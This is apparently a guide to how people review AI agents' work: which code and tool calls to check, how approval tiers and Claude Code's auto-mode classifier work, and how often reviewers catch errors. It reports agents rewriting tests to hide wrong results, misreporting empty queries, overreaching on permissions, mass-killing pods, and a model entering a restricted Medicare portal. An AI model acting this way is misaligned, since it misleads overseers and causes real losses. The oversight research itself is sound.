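The reviewer should list every package the change adds and check who publishes it, how long it has existed and whether established projects use it. A new package with a plausible name and no history needs an explanation. Most changes add few packages or none, so this takes little time. Installing a package can also run its code before any reviewer sees the change, so the installation command is a separate risk.

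### A reading order

The reviewer can first read what the change was meant to do, then the tests, then any code that touches money, access or stored data, and finally the path that produces the main output. This order is based on the losses involved and the failures described above.

The reviewer should start with the person's original instruction and write down each requirement. They should read the agent's summary second, because it may describe what the agent intended rather than what the code does. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) recommends having the agent record what it was trying to do and which alternatives it ruled out, since this reasoning is usually lost once the code is written. The reviewer can also skim the list of changed files at this stage and give priority to any changes that no requirement explains, such as an unexpected edit to the login page.

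The requirements may also point to code the agent did not change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 reviewer comments on agent pull requests named something that already existed elsewhere in the project, and its method misses many such references. In one case, a reviewer pointed an agent to a more commonly used function in a file the change did not touch. A quick search for similar functions can reveal a second copy of a bug that reading the changed lines would not show.

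The reviewer should read the tests next to see what remains unchecked. Osmani warns that an agent may change a program's behaviour and then rewrite a test to match the new, wrong result. For each existing test the agent changed, the reviewer should ask which requirement justifies the new expected value. Deleted tests, skipped tests and lowered thresholds need the same justification. The reviewer can then run the new tests on the old code, as Lu and colleagues do in their benchmark. A test of new behaviour should fail on the old code, and if it passes, it is not testing what changed.

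In a 2019 experiment with 93 developers, Davide Spadini and colleagues found that reviewers who started with the tests caught more defects in the tests than those who didn't, and the same proportion of defects in the main code, but noticed fewer maintenance problems there. Starting with the tests therefore suits a reviewer worried about immediate losses, though the experiment used code written by people.

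Code that moves money, controls who can see or do something, or changes stored data comes third, even if it is only a few lines long. A team can undo a bad layout change in minutes by reverting the code, but that does not restore deleted records or recover a payment. The reviewer should work through specific cases, especially those the tests leave out. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 55.2% named their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approving AI-written changes, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. They relied less on test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. These are self-reports, so they cannot show that the practice catches more bugs.

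Finally, the reviewer traces the main output back to its inputs and reads only the code along that path. In the supplier-cost script, the path runs from the headline totals back through the discount and currency calculations to the invoice file. Reading it was the 20-minute check in the supplier-cost table. Reading the rest of the code would have taken 90 minutes and prevented less than a tenth as much loss. If the path is too tangled to follow in the time available, the reviewer can ask for a smaller change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same survey, reports that limited scope is one reason reviewers are willing to spend time on AI-written code.

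### A discount counted from the wrong date

Suppose a company tells its agent: "Take the 2% discount when we pay within ten days of the invoice date." The agent changes 160 lines in four files. Ninety lines add a discount column to an export, 65 belong to the tests, and five decide how much to pay:

```python
def amount_due(invoice, pay_date):
    days = (pay_date - invoice.received_date).days
    if days <= 10:
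        return invoice.total * Decimal("0.98")
    return invoice.total
```

All the tests pass. The reviewer first writes down the three requirements: the discount is 2%, the limit is ten days, and the count starts from the invoice date.

The agent has left the existing tests alone and added two. One checks that a $1,000 invoice paid after ten days costs $980, and the other checks that one paid after eleven days costs $1,000. The old code never applied a discount, so the first test fails on it and the second passes, as they should. But both tests use a helper that sets each invoice's received date to its invoice date. They would pass whichever date the function used, so the third requirement is untested.

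Knowing what to look for, the reviewer can see that the second line of the payment function counts days from when the company received the invoice. If a $50,000 invoice dated 1 March arrives on 6 March and the company pays it on 14 March, the company owes the full amount because 13 days have passed since the invoice date. But the function counts only eight days and pays $49,000, which is $1,000 too little.

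Mutation testing, which Osmani recommends, changes the code to see whether any test fails. Replacing the received date with the invoice date would leave both tests passing, which would show that they don't check which date the code uses. But standard tools mostly alter operators and constants, so the reviewer would probably have to try this swap by hand.

The reviewer then searches for other uses of `amount_due` and finds that the cost report also calls it, so the mistake makes some suppliers look cheaper than they are. Correcting one line fixes both the payment and the report. The agent should also add a test that uses the dates from the $50,000 example. The test must fail on the agent's first version of the code and pass on the corrected one.

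The reviewer has found the bug without reading the 90 lines that add the export column. Since the agent has confused the two dates once, the next step is to search those lines for `received_date`.

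## Tool calls: which actions wait for a person

The faulty discount function did no harm while it sat in a pull request. If an agent had used it to pay the $50,000 invoice, the company would have underpaid its supplier by $1,000 before anyone read the code.

A tool call can do harm as soon as it runs, so a person often has to check it first while the agent waits. If every call waited, the agent would be idle for much of the day, so the reviewer has to choose which few calls to hold for review.

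The other calls may still need a check later. If an agent opens last year's invoice file by mistake, its report will be wrong, but the reviewer can catch the error by tracing a figure to its source before the report goes out.

### Wrong arguments that look valid

Tool arguments commonly go wrong in four ways.

| Error | Example | Can software reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Told to "cancel my job", an agent picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it | Only if it can look up whose job it is |
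| Wrong value | The agent pays $4,100 instead of $1,400 | Only if the amount breaks a limit |
| Placeholder | The agent leaves "supplier@example.com" in an address field | Yes, if somebody has listed the usual placeholders |
| Excessive scope | Asked to set up read-only billing access, an agent reaches for a role with full administrative control | Only if a rule limits the roles it may grant |

The job and billing examples come from real incidents inside Anthropic, described in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The other two examples are invented.

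Software easily catches the crudest mistakes in tool calls. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) lists those that software can detect from a tool's definition alone, such as a tool that does not exist, a missing argument or an amount given as "lots". These calls fail with an error message before they do anything. But a payment to the wrong supplier's real account uses the right tool and fields, with a correctly formatted number, so the software runs it and reports success.

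Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested whether agents notice such an error. Gurram ran the same tasks twice with the same models on simulated tools, such as a calendar and a set of medical records. In one run, software replaced an argument in the agent's first call with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London or another patient's number. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Some models made few working calls, which hid part of the effect. In the 376 pairs where every call in the altered run went through without an error message, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

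The scoring counted a run as correct only if the agent repeated the call with the right value, so these figures mostly show how rarely agents noticed a problem. The models, which included GPT-4.1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, are old, and current ones may notice more often.

An empty result can be just as misleading. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent built on Qwen3-32B about quality problems at a factory's bonding station. The agent invented an identifier for the station, so its query matched no rows, and the agent reported that the station had no recorded failures.

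Agents seem to choose wrong arguments more often when they can't get the values from the request. In the factory study, the model made up 43% of the identifiers across 72 calls to tools that accepted any text. In Gurram's unaltered runs, the share of runs with the right arguments was at most four percentage points below the share with the right tool calls. Gurram scored only tasks whose required values followed from the request, whereas the factory tools needed internal codes that a user would rarely mention.

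*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents' failures, cites similar evidence that models tend to fill gaps in a tool call instead of asking, as they do in a plan. The reviewer should therefore look most closely at values that appear neither in the user's request nor in any source the agent opened.

### Which actions can run without approval

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by what it would take to undo them. The examples below are from a company's accounts department.

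| Class | What undoing it takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading an invoice | Run |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved version | Editing a private working file | Run, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Booking a room with a small cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help or an open-ended effort | Changing who can log in to the accounts | Ask each time |
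| Irreversible | Nothing can undo it | Sending one supplier's prices to another | Never run without explicit approval |

Even with an undo button, an action is restorable only if a full copy of the earlier state exists, the agent can put it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

The size of an action's effect matters too. If an agent puts every supplier's payments on hold, someone can lift the hold in a minute, but a supplier may cancel a delivery before that happens. A misspelt email to a colleague isn't worth a reviewer's time, even though it can't be recalled.

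It also matters whether an action has effects outside the agent's workspace, meaning the files and systems set aside for its task. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, notes that restoring an agent's state cannot take back what has already reached the outside world.

Two calls to the same tool can need different treatment. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) therefore bases the tier on both the call and its arguments, so deleting a filtered set of records can rank lower than deleting all of them.

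### Three published designs

The simplest of the three designs comes from Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that companies sort an agent's actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run with an operator aware of them, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. A gateway outside the agent enforces the tiers, so they don't depend on the agent following its instructions. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. Each company has to decide what counts as medium or high risk.

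Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has much more specific rules. Its "auto mode", the default on several subscription plans since August 2026, replaces most permission prompts with an automatic classifier and works as follows:

1. The software applies the user's own permission rules and allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches. It ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
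2. It allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. The classifier compares the call with more than twenty block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.
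5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually.

The block rules cover irreversible destruction, sending internal data outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, are "hard denies" that the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

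The official framework comes from Singapore's media and communications regulator. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring approval in four situations:

- The stakes are high, as when the agent edits sensitive data or may create a legal liability.
- The action is irreversible. The framework's examples are permanent deletion, sending messages and making payments.
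- The agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- The user has set a limit, for example on the price of a purchase.

All three designs would normally let an agent read an invoice or edit its own script. They differ when a user tells the agent to pay an invoice. Under the AWS and IMDA criteria, the payment waits for a person because it is irreversible. Claude Code's classifier might allow it because the user asked for it.

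A fixed rule works better for the supplier-cost report, since the company knows in advance which systems handle money. A classifier is more useful for coding, where an agent can issue hundreds of commands and nobody could list them all. Even there, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

IMDA's rule about unusual behaviour is a useful addition to either approach because it can catch a call that makes no sense even if it is easy to undo.

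### What tiering does to the load

Suppose the agent makes 40 tool calls while preparing the supplier-cost report. Of these, 28 read files and databases, and nine edit files in the agent's own working folder, which keeps earlier versions. The other three change outside systems. One updates a supplier's bank account number, one pays an invoice and one emails a supplier about a disputed charge. With tiering, the reviewer must approve these three before they run, and the other 37 run without approval.

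The three checks take four minutes each, or 12 minutes in total. Checking all 40 at that pace would take 160 minutes, more than the whole budget. Even a one-minute glance at each of the other 37 would use up the ten spare minutes and force the reviewer to skip the code check and the checks on three headline figures, which together prevent $540 in losses.

The agent also spends less time waiting. If the reviewer takes 15 minutes on average to answer a request, 40 requests would hold up the agent for ten hours, and three would take 45 minutes. Reviewers may also check each request more carefully when there are fewer of them, since people in a trial by Anthropic missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

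Other kinds of work contain more calls that need approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 8,761 recorded calls from 1,209 ordinary runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model. Their rules would have sent 1,904 calls (22%) to a person, or about 1.6 per run. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without an interruption.

A higher threshold reduces the reviewers' load but lets more harmful calls through. Asking only about high-severity calls would have cut the requests to 1,087. The researchers also had recordings of attacks, in which somebody had planted instructions to mislead the agent, and they could identify the harmful call in 29 of these. The higher threshold would have held nine of the 29 calls for a person, while the full rules would have held all of them. This was a replay, so it can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal or whether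 a person would have refused.

The software firm Dayos, one of the companies in the IMDA framework, has published how it divides internal IT requests between an AI agent and its engineers. It scored the requests for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of these afterwards. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. Engineers handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, without the agent.

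### Small actions that add up

An approval tier that applies to each call separately can let a large total through. Suppose the company lets its agent make payments under $500 without approval. The agent could make thirty payments of $400, or $12,000 in total, without anyone approving them. If it must also ask before its total payments in a run exceed $1,000, it stops for approval before the third payment, with $800 spent.

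The number of things an agent affects matters as much as the amount of money involved. In one incident that Anthropic describes, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of chips in the middle of training jobs. A classifier blocked the commands before they ran. Stopping one process is routine, but a simple limit on the number of pods could also have blocked commands at this scale.

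*POLAR* (2026) searches for calls that would reverse the whole sequence of calls, keeps a running total of the loss, and applies a hard stop where necessary. This is more thorough than a spending limit, but someone has to specify in advance which calls reverse which others and at what cost. For most teams, limits on money, records and recipients per run are easier to set up.

### Tiers set wrongly

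Someone has to decide what each tool can do, and these judgments often differ. Many tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their five classes, compared them with their own draft ratings for 481 tools, and found differences for 118. In 20 of those cases, the tool could have run without approval under its own label but not under the draft rating.

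The draft ratings may be wrong as well. When Sufi reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI model, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. Dayos puts password resets and access requests in its fully automatic tier because it considers them reversible, while Waghmare and Sufi class changes to access and credentials as hard to recover. The stricter view seems safer, since someone who wrongly gets access for even an hour can copy files, and nobody can take those copies back.

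A company can limit the damage by treating any unclassified tool as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do. *L3M* bases a tool's tier on the effects the tool can have. The tool's own declaration can move it to a tier that is harder to undo, but never to an easier one. The agent should not set its own tiers either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by cyber security agencies from five countries, leaves the system's designers or operators to decide when to require approval.

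An action can also be put in too low a tier because its undo does not work as expected. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits every time. A more careful method merged the two versions when the edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged for a person to resolve when both versions had changed the same line. Before an agent relies on an undo, it is therefore worth testing it on a file that someone else has since edited.

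### The same call in a different place

Pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing the same code to a public one can expose company secrets. The two commands may look almost identical, so Claude Code's classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. It also checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

The risk of a call can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Opening a web page is usually harmless, but a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi's rules therefore require approval for any call that could send data out once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. This requirement accounts for 11 of the 29 harmful calls their rules would have stopped. A rule that allowed all reads and stopped all changes would have missed those 11.

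An earlier approval may not apply to a new situation. Anthropic found that when Claude Code's classifier let a dangerous call through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the call as covered by the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. An approval should therefore name the action and its target, and lapse when either changes.

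A call outside the workspace can cause a loss even if it changes nothing, as a breach in Australia shows. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The model was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the model reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access was unauthorised and happened during internal training and evaluation.

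OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, but it did not notify the responsible agency until 10 September, 12 weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). A rule that allows every read would not have stopped an agent from opening those files, and deleting its copies afterwards would not have undone the access. A list of permitted outside systems could have blocked the first attempt.

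### What the reviewer needs to see

An approval request has to be short enough to read and specific enough to check. AWS recommends including a description of the action, its likely impact, the agent's reasoning and the history of the run. IMDA warns against long logs and raw data.

The reviewer should look at the call before reading the agent's reasoning, which may be persuasive even when the call is wrong. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from its classifier for this reason, and in tests the classifier did worse when it could see both the explanations and the results of earlier calls. Nobody has shown that the same is true of people, but reading in this order takes no extra time.

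In the supplier-cost example, the request to change the bank account should show the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers, and where the new number came from. If it came from an email, the agent may have correctly copied a number sent by a fraudster. The reviewer should call the supplier to confirm it, using a phone number the company already had.

Holding a call can also cost money. Checking one of the three calls prevents an average loss of $280, so if the reviewer is away until tomorrow and paying late would forfeit a $400 discount, waiting costs more than the check saves. Having a second reviewer available is better than letting the payment run unchecked, especially if the agent also wants to change that supplier's account number. The reviewer then has to settle the account number first, because the payment will go to whichever account is on record.

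## How many errors a human reviewer catches

The supplier-cost table used reviewer detection rates of 70% for wrong tool calls and 60% for bad decisions, but nobody had measured those rates. In experiments, people checking AI work have caught from about 14% to more than 80% of errors, depending on the kind of error and how the reviewer encountered it. A team that uses a rate from someone else's study could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

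### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor in 2026. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the vendor was measuring. They used Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts as they worked. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The vendor recorded whether the tester did.

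Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught very little that the classifier missed. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

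Testers refused a dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Shorter sessions alone would not fix the problem, because even fresh testers missed about five in six of the commands.

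Ordinary users also seem to approve permission prompts without much scrutiny. They reject 3% of the prompts, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Yet the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve.

The 13-fold gap in rejection rates between plans and prompts suggests that people engage more with plans, which come up less often and affect more of the work. It doesn't show that people review plans 13 times as carefully, because rejection rates don't measure how many errors reviewers catch. A user may reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind or prefer another method, and if only 1% of prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject about 1% of them.

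Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. The comparison was not randomized, however, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

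Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The experiment was also artificial. The testers had no project of their own at risk and might have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The rate for engineers guarding their own database would probably differ from 13.6%. Willison, the developer quoted earlier, accepts that constant prompts don't make people safe, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can cause harm.

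### Why people miss what they are looking for

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, and none reported recognising an inserted case. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so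 those seven were not especially hard to see. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

People are also more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who is good at noticing missing citations may therefore overlook a changed bank account number, because it comes up perhaps once a year.

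Some of these misses are hasty answers. Fleck and Mitroff showed in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people correct many of them if they can go back and change their response. A reviewer can return to a figure in a draft report, but usually not to a command that has already run. Haste doesn't explain all the misses, though, because forcing people to respond more slowly did not fix the problem in a later set of experiments. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

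Attention also declines over a long watch. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 study for the Royal Air Force, people watched a pointer tick around a dial for two hours and reported when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Watching an agent live is similar because the signal disappears in both tasks. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), many people who watched an agent operate a browser missed quick actions such as adding items to a cart. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that in medical screening, the image stays in place until the expert moves on. Reading a finished run is closer to screening, so Mackworth's figures are a poor guide to how many errors a reviewer will miss in one.

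The third mechanism is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. When a computer aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though their gauges contradicted it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls missing an unannounced event an error of omission and following wrong advice an error of commission. An agent's report can cause the first by leaving out a supplier and the second by stating a wrong total.

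People defer less to AI advice when they have already given their own answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged tissue images before and after seeing AI advice. They switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a wrong judgement in another 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and West Point cadets in 3.9%.

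For the six decisions in the supplier-cost report, the reviewer could look at the raw totals and write down which supplier seems cheapest before reading the agent's conclusion. This would be too slow for 120 invoice numbers.

### Experiments on people checking AI work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the kind of check that the supplier-cost reviewer does most often. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly read from it, and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had planted the errors, copying mistakes that language models had made on the same task.

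Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied employees of a large technology company who checked a web-browsing agent's answers. They tried several ways of displaying the agent's run, including a flowchart of its steps, a summary with linked evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A final experiment compared the full record with a version that added the checklist and links.

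In a third study (Biro and colleagues, 2025), primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. They missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

| Reviewers | Error | Share caught | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | Wrong digits in a figure | 82% | Just under a minute |
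| Online workers | Real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% | Just under a minute |
| Online workers | Figure that breaks a stated rule | 31% | Just under a minute |
| Technology employees | Wrong answer, shown with a flowchart | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Technology employees | Wrong answer, shown with linked evidence | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Technology employees | Wrong answer, shown with a checklist | 65% | 9.0 minutes |
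| Technology employees | Wrong answer, full record | 54% | 4.4 minutes |
| Technology employees | Wrong answer, full record plus checklist and links | 54% | 3.9 minutes |
| Physicians | Erroneous draft message | About 33% | Not given |

In the first three rows, people were best at spotting wrong digits, which the strongest agents now produce in only about 1% of figures. They were much worse when they had to apply a definition, but in agents' financial answers, correct numbers with the wrong meaning are more common than wrong digits. The workers spent as long on correct figures as on wrong ones, so time did not help them tell the two apart.

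The 54% in the last experiment is calculated from the published averages, which imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display only because people stopped rejecting correct answers. They also worked a little faster, but they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. The ranking of displays is only suggestive, because each of these studies had 12 people and the three earlier displays were tested on different tasks.

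Many participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. In an earlier round, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent followed sensible steps but estimated the youth price because it could not find it. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

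According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, but they sent 35–45% of the erroneous ones unedited.

Human review can work very well when the reviewer has a separate source of truth. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice software in clinics, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can compare the note with what they remember. But omissions were hard to spot, and in a simulation clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft.

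Small changes to the task affect what people report. When Beck and colleagues required workers to enter the right value for every figure they rejected, the workers missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy did not suffer. If missed errors do more harm than false alarms, it is better to let the reviewer flag a figure with one click and have the agent find the correction. The choice of reviewer also matters, because workers who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did.

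### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is worse than these snapshots suggest because "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent's user has to pursue a goal, follow many steps in close succession and approve actions, all at the same time. As the agent takes over the work, the user gets less practice at the task and loses track of what is going on, and so is badly prepared to step in when something goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

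They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user who approves anything fluent teaches the agent to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next user has even less reason to look closely.

The evidence for short-term fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting decline. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper rather than running an experiment, and their evidence on agents comes partly from developers' own accounts. GitHub data fit their view but have other explanations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate. The rate for other pull requests also fell, to 46%, so AI-written code cannot be the only cause. However, 75% of the developers in *Measuring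 the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) said they read every line of AI code, though they were working on projects they knew well.

Review may still work if a team asks for fewer checks and chooses them better. Removing routine requests leaves reviewers more attention for the rest. It also makes errors more common among the remaining items, and the mammography results suggest that people catch a larger share of errors when that happens. In the supplier-cost report, a reviewer will find about one error per 50 identifiers read, but about one per seven decisions.

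Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since their remedies include limiting which actions need approval and letting people review finished work in batches. They also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. Regular work without AI would help with a weakness in the case for fewer checks, which is that someone who sees only the three hardest calls in each run gets little practice with ordinary ones and may forget what a normal supplier record looks like.

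They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a plan is still unfolding. Their reply seems right for permission prompts, but less so for a finished report, which a reviewer can read at their own pace.

### Paying people to find errors

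Paying reviewers for accuracy becomes ever more expensive as the agent improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extending a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon.

Suppose the agent is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who puts in effort e, on a scale from 0 to 1, catches an error with probability e, and the effort costs the reviewer e²/2 dollars in time and tedium. The company pays R dollars for every final answer that is correct. Extra effort earns the reviewer something only when the agent was wrong, so its marginal value is R × p. Its marginal cost is e, and the reviewer stops where the two are equal:

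e = R × p

The company has to pay the reviewer $5 per correct answer to get an effort of 0.5 if the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and $50 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Paying only for a random subset of answers doesn't help, because the reward on that subset must rise to compensate. Yin and colleagues show that more elaborate ways of paying for accuracy also need payments that grow without limit as the agent's error rate approaches zero, though possibly more slowly.

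Their solution is to plant errors and pay the reviewer for catching them. If the company deliberately makes 5% of the answers wrong and pays $10 for each one the reviewer corrects, the reviewer's effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, however good the agent becomes. The bonuses average 25 cents per answer.

This model assumes a reviewer who knows the odds, cares only about money and effort, and can't tell which errors are planted. Real people may already be trying their best. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference, though the small prize and poor odds of winning could explain that. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* offers some support for rewarding the right thing. People found more rare targets when those earned a larger reward than common ones, although how often a target appeared had a stronger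 effect.

### Measuring a team's detection rate with seeded errors

Planted errors are useful even if nobody earns a bonus, because they show how much a team misses. Airport security already uses them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners learn that it was a test as soon as they spot it, and they must retrain if their monthly results fall below a standard.

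To do the same with agent work, a team can collect mistakes its agents have made, plant copies in items awaiting review, and record whether the reviewer flags each one. Errors that customers or later audits found are especially valuable, because a test that uses only errors reviewers caught will be too easy. The team needs to keep a list of the planted errors, remove them all before the work goes out, and ensure that no tool call with a planted error in its arguments can run.

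Suppose reviewers find 12 of 40 seeded errors. The estimated detection rate is 12/40, or 30%. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion p̂ from n trials, the Wilson interval, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a team's reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, the 95% Wilson interval for their catch rate runs from 18% to 45%. The team can be fairly sure that they miss more than half of such errors, but not whether they catch one in five or two in five. Catching 48 of 160 would narrow the interval to between 23% and 38%.

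The average detection rate can hide large differences between types of error. If the 40 seeds were 20 wrong digits and 20 bad decisions, the reviewers might have found ten of the wrong digits (50%) and two of the bad decisions (10%), for an average of 30%. If bad decisions make up 80% of the agent's real errors, the team's true detection rate would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%, or 18%. The team therefore has to match the seeds to the real mix of errors or reweight the results in this way. The corrected rate is also the one to use when estimating errors from a random sample.

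Seeds should also be sparse. Evans and colleagues added their cases so slowly that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. If a team reviews 2,000 items a month and 40 are wrong, planting 40 seeds in one month would double the error rate and could make reviewers unusually alert. Planting ten a month for four months would raise the rate by only a quarter. Checking 40 seeds at three minutes each takes two hours, which is the whole budget for one supplier-cost report, so it makes sense to spread the work across a team.

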